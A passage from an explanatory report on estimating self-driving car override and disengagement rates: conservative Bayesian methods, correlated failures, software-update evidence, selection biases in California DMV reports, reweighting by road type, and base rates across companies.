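| Waymo's full record | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Zoox's full record | 0.492 | 0.518 | 0.171 |

The highest estimate is ten times the lowest when there are no events, but only about 1.5 times the lowest when there are 300. If the newcomer adopts Waymo's record, it would report almost the same rate whether its drivers had taken over three times or never in its own 20,000 miles.

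### Conservative Bayesian inference

A gamma prior also requires more detailed beliefs than anyone could justify. An engineer might have good reasons to be 90% sure that a failure rate is below some target, but not to assign a probability of exactly 3.1% to one narrow range of rates and 2.7% to the next. When there are few or no failures, those invented details can determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids inventing details of the prior distribution. Researchers first developed it for systems such as nuclear reactor protection. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to self-driving cars and extended it to tests in which some failures occur. The method has three steps.

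1. State only the beliefs that can be defended. In their example, the company aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor is 90% confident that it has succeeded, perhaps because engineers have thoroughly checked a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop. The assessor is also certain that the death rate cannot be below one per 10¹⁵ miles, since tires and engines sometimes fail.
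2. Among all the priors that fit those beliefs, find the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test. The claim here is that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If nobody has died, the worst prior puts 90% exactly on the target, because any better car would gain more from a clean record. It puts the other 10% just above the human death rate, because a car only slightly worse than a person is the hardest bad car to expose.
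3. Update that prior with the test miles and report the confidence that remains.

For a test without deaths, the last step reduces to

odds that the claim is true = θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^((u − g)T),

where θ is the starting confidence, u is the human death rate and g is the target. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the assessor starts at 9 to 1. The difference u − g is 1.079 deaths per 100 million miles, so

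T = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ 1.079 × 100 million ≈ 69 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues give the results for starting confidences of 10% and 90%, and the formula gives the other two:

| Starting confidence that the car meets the target | Death-free miles for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

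Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles is almost the same as the figure for an assessor who starts at 50%, but the two results mean different things. Kalra and Paddock's result means that a car less safe than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without killing anyone. The Bayesian result is a 95% probability, given the assessor's stated beliefs, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

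An assessor who starts at 90% confidence needs only a quarter of the miles, but those 69 million miles raise confidence only to 95%. Someone who started at 95% would not need to test the car at all. The argument then depends on how anyone could be 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than a person. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest looking at how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be sound. That would be reasonable for a simple emergency brake but is much harder for a trained driving model, because such a history barely exists.

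The method is more practical for more frequent events. With a target of one failure per 10,000 miles and the same 90% starting confidence, about 830 failure-free miles are enough to support a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles, while the zero-event bound requires about 3,000. The method never supports a limit stricter than the target, however far the car drives, because the assessor has stated no belief about how likely the car is to be better than the target.

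The worst prior also depends on whether the assessor wants the expected death rate or the confidence in a limit. Zhao and colleagues show that using one prior in place of the other makes the result too optimistic, even though each is conservative for its own purpose.

### After the first failure

Suppose the company reaches its 69 million miles and then one of its cars kills someone. The company blames bad luck and asks to continue testing the same car. With the zero-event method, the death would raise the total needed by 160 million miles, from 275 million to 435 million. With the conservative formula, the company would need roughly 1.5 billion more miles.

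After a death, the worst prior shifts the 90% to the lowest possible rate, one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because a car that safe would almost never kill anyone and the death therefore counts heavily against it. The result now depends strongly on the lowest possible rate, which hardly mattered before. If the assessor set that rate at one per 10¹² miles, the company would need about 850 million extra miles instead of 1.5 billion. Nobody can measure either rate, so an assessor should report how much the answer changes with the rate chosen.

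Zhao and colleagues also calculated how far a fleet with 43 deaths would have to drive to show a death rate at least 20% below the human one. It would need 6.4 billion miles with a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely beforehand, and 78.9 billion with the conservative prior. They compare this with 4.97 billion miles from Kalra and Paddock's method, but that is the distance a fleet that really is 20% safer would need to show only that it is no worse than human drivers, which is an easier claim.

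### When one mile resembles the last

All these calculations assume that each mile is an independent trial. The clusters in the disengagement records are a reason to doubt this, and a record with no events cannot show how large the clusters would be. If needed overrides usually come in groups of five, a record with no events limits the rate of groups to 3 ÷ T, so the rate of overrides could be as high as 15 ÷ T.

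Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, used a form of conservative Bayesian inference that allows for doubt about whether runs are independent. In their model, the chance that a run fails can depend on whether the previous run failed, and the assessor states how likely it is that failures tend to cluster. They found that as a record without failures grows, confidence rises at first but can eventually fall.

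In one of their examples, the target is one failure in 100,000 runs and the claim is that the rate is at most one in 10,000. A system that exactly meets the target has only a 0.005% chance of completing a million independent runs without failing. A system just over the claimed limit would have about a 99.99% chance, however long the test lasted, if its runs were perfectly linked so that one success guaranteed the next. As the clean record grows, the worst prior shifts toward the system with linked runs.

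Perfect linking is extreme, but milder forms are realistic. A fleet may spend every day on the same quiet streets, or the people checking the logs may overlook the same type of failure every time. More miles of the same kind would not reveal either problem, so the company would have to vary the routes or audit the logs.

Even slight doubt about independence can greatly weaken the limit an assessor can claim. After 100,000 failure-free tests, with the same target, an assessor who assumes independence can be 99% confident that the system fails no more than about once in 21,000 runs. If the assessor instead gives clustering a probability of just 0.35%, the limit rises to one in 10. It rises much less if the system might have no faults at all, which is conceivable for a simple reactor shutdown system but not for learned driving software.

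A few failures can help in the long run, because a mixture of successes and failures proves that the runs are not perfectly linked, so confidence can keep rising afterward. But each failure still greatly increases the amount of testing needed, especially if failures happen back to back.

### Predicting Waymo's next disengagement

Software updates also break the assumption of a constant rate. One response is to model the improvement, as Zhao and colleagues did with 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's testing. They used eight growth models from conventional software engineering, including the Musa-Okumoto curve. After every disengagement, each model predicted how far the cars would drive before the next one.

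To judge the predictions, the researchers calculated the probability each model had assigned to a gap no longer than the one that followed. If a model is well calibrated, this probability is at most 10% for 10% of the gaps, at most 50% for half of them, and so on. Most models failed this check. The Goel-Okumoto model predicted longer gaps than occurred, while two others predicted shorter ones. The Musa-Okumoto model was the best calibrated.

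The researchers then corrected each model using its own past errors. This brought the forecasts closer together and removed most of the bias, although it made Musa-Okumoto's forecasts slightly more pessimistic. After the 400th disengagement, four of the five corrected models they compared were about equally accurate, and Goel-Okumoto was worse. Those four all gave a median distance to the next disengagement of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If the rate stays constant between one disengagement and the next, the median is 69% of the average, so the average would be about 10,000 to 11,500 miles. That is close to Waymo's average of 12,099 miles for 2017 to 2019.

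The test was easier than it sounds, because the data contained only monthly totals. The researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated this to see whether the results changed. The test is therefore evidence that the models could follow a monthly trend, but not that they could predict individual gaps between disengagements.

Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. A falling trend does not mean every update was an improvement. If the latest one made the software worse, the model cannot reflect that until new disengagements arrive. That delay may be acceptable for an event that happens every 10,000 miles, but if the event happens every million miles, the worse version could be in service for months.

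### Counting an old version's miles

Needed overrides are usually too rare for growth models, so a company with new software has to decide how much weight to give the old version's miles. Suppose the old version drove 300,000 miles without a needed override and the new one has driven 30,000, also without one. The new version's miles alone give an upper limit of 3 ÷ 30,000, or 0.1 per 1,000 miles. Adding all the old miles gives 3 ÷ 330,000, or about 0.009 per 1,000 miles, which is 11 times lower.

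The old miles can count in full only if the new version is certainly no worse than the old one. If the new version needs 0.05 overrides per 1,000 miles, the combined limit is too low by a factor of 5.5. The company might not notice, because a version with that rate still has a 22% chance of driving 30,000 miles without needing an override.

Zhao and colleagues extended the conservative method to assessors who are fairly sure of the improvement but not certain. They kept the earlier example, with a 90% starting confidence that the old version meets its target and 69 million miles driven by that version without a death. The new version then needs the following miles to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers:

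| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Death-free miles the new version must drive |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version has to drive more than twice as far as the old one did, even though the assessor thinks it is probably no worse. This is because the assessor started with a strong belief about the old version's safety but has none about the new version's, apart from the comparison. Any separate evidence about the new version, such as fresh simulations, should also go into the calculation.

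More miles on the old version help only up to a point. An assessor who is 99% sure that the update did not make the system worse needs no miles on the new version once the old one has driven about 93 million. But after about 14 billion, the new version would need testing again, because the old version's record would be so good that, in the worst case, the most likely explanation is that it was nearly perfect and the update made it worse. No fleet has driven close to that far. An assessor who is only 80% sure always needs some miles on the new version, however many the old one has driven.

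Confidence that an update is "no worse" therefore needs separate evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest running each new version through simulations and a library of earlier test cases before release. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about learned systems, ask separately whether the planned change is adequate and whether engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly. Passing old test cases is good evidence that the update did not bring back known mistakes, but weaker evidence about new ones, because retraining a model can change its behavior in scenes nobody thought to test.

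The same method can carry evidence from one set of conditions to another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer, when difficult scenes make up 9% of its driving instead of 14%. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous and, unlike the 2020 study, also state a direct belief about the car's safety in the new conditions. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones, and extra winter evidence added less and less. They leave cases where the software is updated and the conditions also change to future work.

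A company can also release its cars gradually, so that less depends on the evidence at each stage. Salako and Muhammad describe a method for this called "confidence bootstrapping." At each stage, the company calculates a conservative lower limit on the chance of operating without a failure for a set period, and safe driving during that period supports the next stage. For example, it could start with 50 cars for a month and add more only if those have no failures. If it updates the software between stages, it again has to show that the new version is no worse.

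## How selection distorts the recorded rates

The methods so far take the recorded counts and miles as given. But a published rate includes only the driving that a rule covers and the events that a company reports, and its confidence interval doesn't account for the driving and events left out.

Suppose a company's employees supervise its driving software for a million miles in a year and override it 1,000 times. The table shows how many of those overrides would appear in California's old disengagement report.

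| What remains | Overrides | Miles | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All supervised driving | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |
| After excluding Level 2 cars | 400 | 700,000 | 0.57 |
| After excluding other states and private roads | 120 | 300,000 | 0.40 |
| After excluding overrides the company considers not reportable | 30 | 300,000 | 0.10 |

The published rate is a tenth of the company's actual override rate, even if every number in the report is accurate. The first two exclusions remove both miles and overrides. They lower the rate here only because the excluded driving needed more overrides per mile than the rest, and they would raise it if that driving had needed fewer. The last exclusion removes overrides but keeps the miles, so it always lowers the rate.

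Drone records lose events too. Leaving out Skyward's 30 flights without data, for example, made its cellular link look more reliable.

### Systems that never report

Tesla has reported very little driving in California because the state's disengagement reports never covered Level 2 systems. According to Consumer Watchdog, it reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles in 2016, or one every 3 miles. It then reported no autonomous miles until 2019, when it drove 12.2 miles without a disengagement. Tesla explained that this was a single demonstration run around its Palo Alto headquarters, as quoted by Hawkins in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. CBT News reports that Tesla has logged no test miles in the state since, which leaves its total at 562.

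Tesla recorded no disengagements over 12.2 miles in 2019, so a ranking by disengagement rate would have put it first. But with so few miles, the upper bound on its rate is one disengagement every 4 miles, barely better than its rate in 2016.

Tesla launched a service called "Robotaxi" in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025, but Statement's *Big promises, zero miles* explains that human drivers operate the cars with Tesla's driver-assistance software. The drivers' takeovers do not enter the test record.

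Level 2 drivers probably take over more often per mile than test drivers in more advanced cars, so excluding them makes driving software as a whole look more independent than it is. Statistical adjustment can't correct this because the reports contain no Level 2 data. An analyst would need to get takeover counts and mileage from the carmaker or limit the conclusion to Level 3 and above.

Analysts can add a similar bias by choosing which companies to study. The last section's prior was 0.255 disengagements per 1,000 miles, the average for the four companies in Hong and colleagues' study. In 2019, according to Hawkins, Apple reported 8.35, Aurora 10.6 and Lyft 38.8. Some small programs reported very low rates, including Baidu at 0.055, but a new company that used the four-company average could easily expect too few overrides. A better prior would draw on every company that reported at a similar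 stage of development, including those that later gave up.

### Miles outside the record

California's table covers only driving on the state's public roads. Waymo drove 1.45 million test miles there in 2019 and 6.1 million around Phoenix, so the table included about a fifth of the combined miles. Whether leaving out the Phoenix miles raises or lowers the recorded rate depends on which state had the harder driving.

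Takeovers outside California usually become public only if there is a crash. In August 2025 a Nuro test driver in Houston switched off the software several seconds before reaching an intersection, and the car was yielding when another vehicle hit it from behind. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the federal filing, which was required because the software had been driving within 30 seconds of the impact. Without the crash, the takeover would have appeared in neither California's table nor the federal one. Companies could fill this gap by publishing takeovers and miles for every state where they test.

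Including driverless test miles also lowers the recorded takeover rate. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) lists 5.80 million miles with a safety driver and 3.27 million without one for the year to November 2023. Dividing the 6,584 disengagements that Ward counted by all these miles gives 0.73 per 1,000 miles. If nearly all of them happened with a safety driver on board, the rate for miles with a driver was 1.13 per 1,000, more than 50% higher.

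Once a company's system works well in a district, the company can carry paying passengers there under a deployment permit, and those miles no longer appear in the test record. The remaining test miles are more likely to involve new vehicles, unfamiliar streets or bad weather, so the recorded rate overstates how often the deployed system would need help. Waymo's disengagements jumped in 2021, when it introduced a new series of vehicles, which shows how much new equipment can affect the count.

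Companies that fail also stop testing, which biases an average in the other direction. For example, a table of companies still testing today cannot include Cruise's later results.

The 2026 rules require mileage reports from deployed fleets, but these can't show how often a test driver would have taken over in a driverless taxi. A company could estimate that by putting trained drivers back in the cars for a random sample of its commercial trips.

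### Easy roads and hard roads

The mix of roads can change a rate even when the software and the reporting rule stay the same. Suppose a system needs 0.1 overrides per 1,000 miles on freeways and 2 in cities. Its overall rate is

(freeway share × 0.1) + (city share × 2).

A system that needs 0.1 overrides per 1,000 miles on freeways and 2 on other roads will average 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29 per 1,000 miles if 90% of its driving is on freeways, or about one override every 3,400 miles. If the freeway share falls to 50%, the average rises to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.05, or about one every 950 miles, although the system performs exactly as before on both kinds of road.

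Boggs and colleagues found that test cars were more likely to disengage on freeways than on streets. Freeways are therefore not always easier, and analysts have to determine the direction of the bias from each system's own data. Time of day and weather can bias the recorded rates as road type does.

Regulators can also change the mix of freeway and city miles. In November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Any rate that combines freeway and city miles could shift after that date without a change in the software.

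### Nuro's worse year

Nuro develops the driving software for Uber's planned robotaxi service. It reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Its average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles to 646, which means its rate rose from 0.49 to 1.55 per 1,000 miles.

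Chance is unlikely to explain the rise in Nuro's disengagement rate. The Poisson intervals are 0.40 to 0.59 for 2024 and 1.36 to 1.76 for 2025, and they would not overlap even if widened to allow for disengagements as clustered as Pony AI's.

Consumer Watchdog treated the figures as evidence that Nuro's technology was unproven and not ready for the public. Its headline claimed that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention, but at a constant average rate of one disengagement per 646 miles, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would have had none. The group was also campaigning against a ballot measure, proposed by Uber, to limit injury lawsuits. *Uber License to Kill* (2026), which it published as part of that campaign, called Nuro's testing record "abysmal."

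Nuro does not seem to have replied publicly. Hawkins interviewed its co-chief executive, Dave Ferguson, in 2026 for *Why Nuro thinks being a robotaxi ‘second mover’ gives it an advantage*, but the article does not mention the disengagements. Ferguson said Nuro intended to publish some driving statistics.

A change of routes could have produced the whole increase. At the invented system's rates, increasing the share of city driving from 20% to 76% would raise the overall rate from 0.49 to 1.55. Nuro's actual rates by road type are unknown, so this shows only that the explanation is possible. The company switched from delivery to robotaxis in 2024, which may have led it to test on busier streets.

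The new robotaxi probably explains little. Nuro's partner Lucid delivered the first cars in September 2025, and Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) reported in late October, a month before the reporting year ended, that people were still driving them manually. Other possible explanations are worse software, more cautious drivers and a broader reading of the reporting rule.

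Nuro's older figures are another reason not to treat its rate as a direct measure of its software. In 2019 it reported one disengagement every 2,022 miles, almost the same as in 2024. If its software improved over those five years, its tests must have become harder, its drivers quicker to take over, or its reporting more complete.

The California DMV has since allowed Nuro to test the new cars without a driver, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*. The approval is not strong evidence that the 2025 figures were harmless. In *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), SFCTA had complained that the DMV's draft rules set no numerical standard for acceptable risk.

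To find out whether routes explain the change, an analyst would need Nuro's miles and disengagements by road type for both years. The old reports give each disengagement's road type, but Hong and colleagues describe the mileage as monthly totals for each car. A partial test is still possible. If only the mix of roads changes, overrides per total mile cannot rise on both freeways and city streets, because a larger share of city miles means a smaller share of freeway miles. In the invented example, freeway overrides fall from 9 to 5 per 100,000 total miles, while city overrides rise from 20 to 100. If Nuro's disengagements per total mile rose on every type of road, a shift between road types cannot be the full explanation.

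That test would not detect a move from quiet streets to busy ones, since both appear as "street" in the reports. Nuro could settle the question by having the same drivers test its 2024 and 2025 software on the same routes.

### Which takeovers a company considers reportable

Apple changed its threshold for reporting disengagements partway through its first report, which shows how much a definition can affect the recorded rate. The table uses figures from MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019).

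| Period | Events reported | Miles | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 76,557 takeovers and software disengagements | 24,604 | 0.32 |
| July to November 2018 | 28 "Important Disengagements" | 56,135 | 2,005 |

The distance between recorded disengagements increased more than 6,000-fold. Apple's software may have improved, but the new threshold must account for most of the change. Apple's letter to the state, quoted by AppleInsider, defined important disengagements as those that could have led to a traffic violation or an event affecting safety. This definition is close to that of a needed override, if the bad outcome is a collision or traffic violation. The earlier count included every time a driver took over for a construction zone or an approaching emergency vehicle, as Apple's policy required.

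In 2019 Apple reported 63 disengagements in 7,544 miles, or one every 120 miles. Apple had said it expected to keep focusing on important disengagements. If it did, its rate of important disengagements rose about 17-fold in a year. The published numbers do not show whether the software, the routes or Apple's judgments about which disengagements were important had changed.

Full counts from other companies are also high. Morris (2017) reports that, according to leaked documents, Uber's drivers took over every 0.8 miles in one week of March 2017, counting every kind of disengagement. Schwall and colleagues note that Waymo's full rate in Phoenix was far above the rate it reported in California, where the definition covered only certain safety-relevant disengagements.

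A company could correct for its reporting threshold by publishing the full count, the reportable count, and the rule it used to separate them. An outsider could then calculate a rate under either definition and notice when the threshold changed.

The 2026 rules still leave room for judgment. In comments on a late draft, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), called the definition of a system failure "entirely subjective." It also warned that a company might not count a car as immobilized while the car waited 10, 20 or 30 minutes for a remote worker. The threshold for hard braking could exclude almost all of San Francisco, because hardly any of its roads except freeways have a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

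### What companies withhold

A report can include an event but omit the details an analyst needs to judge it. In 2018 the California DMV asked eight companies to clarify their reports for 2017. According to The Drive, Waymo responded by disclosing that one of its cars had failed to see a signal prohibiting a right turn on red. This did not change Waymo's count of 63 disengagements in 352,545 miles, but it made it easier to judge whether one of those disengagements was needed.

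On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The California State Assembly says that the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the dragging. A table of crashes would show one event whether or not Cruise disclosed the dragging, and it would leave out the dragging itself, which most clearly called for human intervention.

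Analysts who treat vague entries as harmless will underestimate the share of overrides that were needed. Companies also withhold some categories of data, such as how often they use remote assistance. Fortune (2023) reports that San Francisco officials had criticized Waymo and Cruise for trying to keep basic operating data confidential.

SFCTA wanted the state to let the public challenge confidentiality claims. Where publication would reveal real trade secrets, the agency could inspect a random sample of events privately and publish the share that companies had described accurately.

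### What a published rate rewards

A low disengagement rate is good publicity. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had halved to 0.09 per 1,000 miles and wrote that the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job." A year later, when its rate had fallen further to 0.076, the company said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology.

A company can lower its rate without improving its software, most easily by choosing where to drive. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Hawkins that if he wanted to look good, he would "do a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and test seriously elsewhere. Permit rules can also encourage easy miles. The April 2025 draft required 50,000 test miles before a company could move to the next kind of permit. SFCTA pointed out that a company could claim the whole state as its operating domain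 and qualify by driving the length of California and back 30 times.

Publishing disengagement rates also encourages late takeovers, which make unneeded overrides rarer but missed ones more likely. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* notes that the reports for 2015 to 2017 included how long drivers took to take control after an alert. That measure omits takeovers that drivers started without an alert, and researchers could not use it to check later reports.

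Companies also have an incentive to favor narrow definitions. In 2017, Apple asked the California DMV to "amend or clarify" its disengagement reporting rules, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks California DMV to Make Changes to Autonomous Vehicle Testing Policies* (2017). Apple was reasonably concerned about media coverage of inconsistent reports, but its proposal would also have reduced what the public could see.

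None of this proves that a company chose easy roads or told its drivers to wait before taking over to improve its figures. Cruise and Zoox tested in the center of San Francisco even though doing so probably made their rates worse.

### Whether a flawed record is better than none

Companies criticized the reports most strongly in early 2020. Cruise called it a "myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of whether a vehicle is ready for commercial use, and Aurora called the numbers "misguided." The industry analyst Sam Abuelsamid considered them "effectively meaningless" because companies test in different places and decide when to disengage. He preferred a standard performance test that every company would have to pass before using public roads.

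Cruise's history supports its argument, because similar disengagement rates did not predict how differently Cruise and Waymo would fare. In 2019 Cruise reported one disengagement every 12,221 miles, close to Waymo's 13,219. Four years later Cruise lost its permit, and it never regained permission to operate without a driver, while Waymo went on to run thousands of driverless taxis.

Kyle Vogt of Cruise said the data was "really great for giving the public a sense of what's happening," according to GM Authority (2020). Hawkins said the reports seemed to be "the only scrap of transparency" on the industry's progress, since other states required almost nothing. Smith thought companies should release test summaries with more detail and context, but none had done so.

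As critics say, the reports cannot be used to rank companies. If Apple's threshold could change its figure by a factor of thousands, even a hundredfold gap between two companies might come mostly from definitions. But outsiders can still use the reports to decide what to ask about. Without them, nobody outside Nuro would know there was a change in 2025 to explain.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, similarly distinguish monitoring a system from comparing it with others. They propose that anyone making a comparison first specify the ability being compared, the events and exposure that measure it, the operating domain, how the data were collected and what the system is being compared with. This would expose many bad comparisons, but it cannot supply missing data.

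### Reweighting to the planned routes

If a company records both overrides and miles by road type, it can calculate a separate rate for each. This is called stratifying. It can then weight those rates by the mix of roads it expects to use:

expected rate = the sum over road types of (planned share of miles × rate on that type).

Suppose the invented system drives 90,000 freeway miles with 9 overrides and 10,000 city miles with 20. The recorded rate is 0.29 per 1,000 miles. A taxi service that plans to do 80% of its driving in cities should expect

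0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.62 per 1,000 miles,

more than five times as many. But the city rate comes from only 20 events, so its 95% interval is 1.22 to 3.09, and the expected rate could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.5. Reweighting corrects the bias by relying on the smaller part of the data, which makes the result less precise. It also requires some experience of every type of road in the plan. If the cars have never driven in snow, no weighting will give a rate for snow.

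The Robot Report noted that critics were already asking in 2019 for the state's data to reflect the difficulty of the driving. The new system failure reports give coordinates, so an analyst can map the failures, but cannot calculate local failure rates because the mileage reports still do not divide the miles by place. SFMTA had asked for miles by county and large city, and it wrote that the DMV had declined without comment.

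Companies can produce such data when they choose to. Waymo (2025) lists files that give its driverless miles by location and the number of crashes expected of human drivers, using a benchmark adjusted for where its cars drove. The files are for comparing crashes, but the same breakdown of miles would work for overrides.

### Estimating missing events from two records

Two records of the same driving can show roughly how much each one misses. Suppose a company's takeover log lists 40 needed overrides. Reviewers who have not seen the log watch the camera recordings and find 30, of which 24 are also in the log. The log therefore contains 80% of the events the reviewers found. If it contains 80% of all needed overrides, the total is

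40 ÷ 0.8 = 50.

The two records together list 46 different events, so about four are in neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Estimating the total number of events from the overlap between drivers' and reviewers' records works only if both records cover the same miles and the same kind of event, and if appearing in one does not make an event more likely to appear in the other. Takeovers often violate the last condition, because a violent swerve is easy for both the driver and the reviewers to notice. This makes the overlap too large, so the estimated total is too low.

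An analyst could do a rough version of this check with public records, by searching the companies' annual reports for the disengagements that came just before 26 of the San Francisco crashes. The share found would probably overstate how completely companies report takeovers overall, because a takeover just before a crash is hard to leave out. A low share would therefore be strong evidence that the reports are missing events.

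### Reporting bounds

When the missing data can't be recovered, an analyst can calculate the lowest and highest rates that fit what is known. Suppose the invented system's report gives 29 overrides over 90,000 freeway miles and 10,000 city miles, but not where the overrides happened. The company plans a service that is half freeway and half city driving.

If all 29 overrides happened on freeways, the expected rate is 0.5 × 29 ÷ 90 = 0.16 per 1,000 miles. If all happened in cities, it is 0.5 × 29 ÷ 10 = 1.45. The correct figure, 1.05, lies between these bounds. If the company might have reported only half of its overrides, the upper bound doubles to 2.9.

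A range of 0.16 to 2.9 is too wide for staffing decisions, and it does not yet account for chance variation. Knowing the type of road for each override would help most. If the report gave this, and the company had reported at least half of the overrides on each type, the range would shrink to between 1.05 and 2.1.

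## Using one system's rate to predict another's

A company with a new system has little or no record of its own, so it may borrow another company's rate as a base rate. That works if four premises hold:

1. The record counts the kind of override the company wants to predict.
2. The recorded operation resembles the planned one.
3. The new system resembles the recorded systems.
4. The new system's human overseers will step in about as readily as the people in the record did.

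The expected number of overrides is then the recorded rate multiplied by the planned exposure. None of the assumptions is ever exactly true, so a planner has to judge how far off each one is and whether better data could correct the error.

### Where the premises fail

Staffing studies often use disengagement rates in place of the rate at which vehicles request remote help. Daw and colleagues did this, as did Goodall (2020) in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, though Goodall acknowledged that the two rates differ. The error can be very large, since Cruise's remote assistance sessions in 2023 were at least 1,600 times as frequent as its earlier disengagements. A company that wants to predict takeovers by test drivers mostly avoids this problem. One that wants to predict requests could count both requests and disengagements during a trial and use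 the ratio to convert between them, though another company's ratio may be very different.

Reweighting can correct for differences in route mix, but unusual days are harder to allow for. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm this. Waymo adopted these checks early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller power outages. In December 2025 an outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and the requests arrived faster than agents could answer them. Even a company's own record on the same streets can therefore be a poor guide once its fleet has grown. The best approach is to use the base rate only for ordinary days and plan for emergencies separately.

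The new system may also have different sensors, training data or software from the recorded ones. Waymo's new vehicles, for example, disengaged far more often in 2021 than its older ones had. But the prediction can still be justified if nobody has a reason to expect the new system to do better or worse than one picked at random from the group, even if it doesn't resemble any particular recorded system. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. The differences within the group then show how wrong the prediction could be.

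Finally, people may oversee the new system differently. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that a remote operator's situation awareness differs significantly from an in-car driver's. The controls can also affect how often people take over. In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) let people guide sidewalk robots by typing an instruction, sketching a path or drawing an arrow, instead of steering continuously. They report over 44% fewer takeovers under similar conditions. One instruction can guide a robot for some time, so the drop does not prove that the robots ran into fewer difficulties.

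A company could measure this effect by having its overseers first supervise a system with a known override rate. If they take over twice as often as the overseers in its record did, the company should expect a similar difference with the new system.

The argument is therefore reasonable for predicting how often test drivers will take over on similar streets, but very weak for predicting how often a driverless fleet will request help.

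### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group that supplies a base rate. A narrow class contains systems that are more alike, but usually fewer of them.

A company's cars are a good reference class for another car from that company. Hong and colleagues found the most variation between cars at Zoox, where the estimated variance across 32 cars was still only 0.02. The variance between the four companies' rates, on a comparable logarithmic scale, is 0.74. Zoox could therefore predict the rate of a 33rd car with the same software much better than anyone could predict a fifth company's rate.

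Hong and colleagues chose these four from 34 reporting companies because they had tested extensively, so the four are a better reference class for a new company with a similarly large testing program than for one with a small program.

Once a company has chosen a class, it can estimate a new system's rate from the group's average alone, from its own trial alone, or from a mixture of the two. The mixture, called partial pooling, treats each system's true rate as a draw from a distribution of possible rates. The more similar the recorded systems' rates are, the more data from the new system it takes to move its estimate away from their average.

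### Predicting a fifth company

The four companies' rates were 0.083, 0.120, 0.225 and 0.593 disengagements per 1,000 miles. The prediction for a fifth takes six steps:

1. Take natural logarithms, because the rates differ by multiples. This gives −2.49, −2.12, −1.49 and −0.52.
2. Average them. The result is −1.66, which converts back to a central rate of 0.19 per 1,000 miles.
3. Calculate their standard deviation, which is 0.86.
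4. Multiply by √(1 + 1/4) to allow for error in the average itself. This gives 0.96.
5. Multiply by 3.18 to get a margin of 3.06. The usual multiplier for a 95% interval is 1.96, but four companies give a poor estimate of the spread, so the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom requires a larger one.
6. Subtract the margin from −1.66 and add it to −1.66, then convert both results back to rates.

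The 95% prediction interval runs from about 0.009 to 4 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or from one every 110,000 miles to one every 250.

The upper limit of the prediction interval for a fifth company is about 450 times the lower one. The Poisson interval for Waymo alone is 0.072 to 0.094, with an upper limit only 1.3 times the lower. Waymo's interval measures how precisely its miles determine its own average rate, not how much rates vary between companies. If Waymo had driven ten times as far at the same rate, its interval would have shrunk, but the prediction for a fifth company would hardly have changed.

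Much of the interval's width comes from having only four companies. If the center and spread of company rates were known exactly, the interval would be 0.035 to 1.03. The gamma prior in the earlier example rested on a similar assumption, so its 95% range was only about 0.01 to 0.9.

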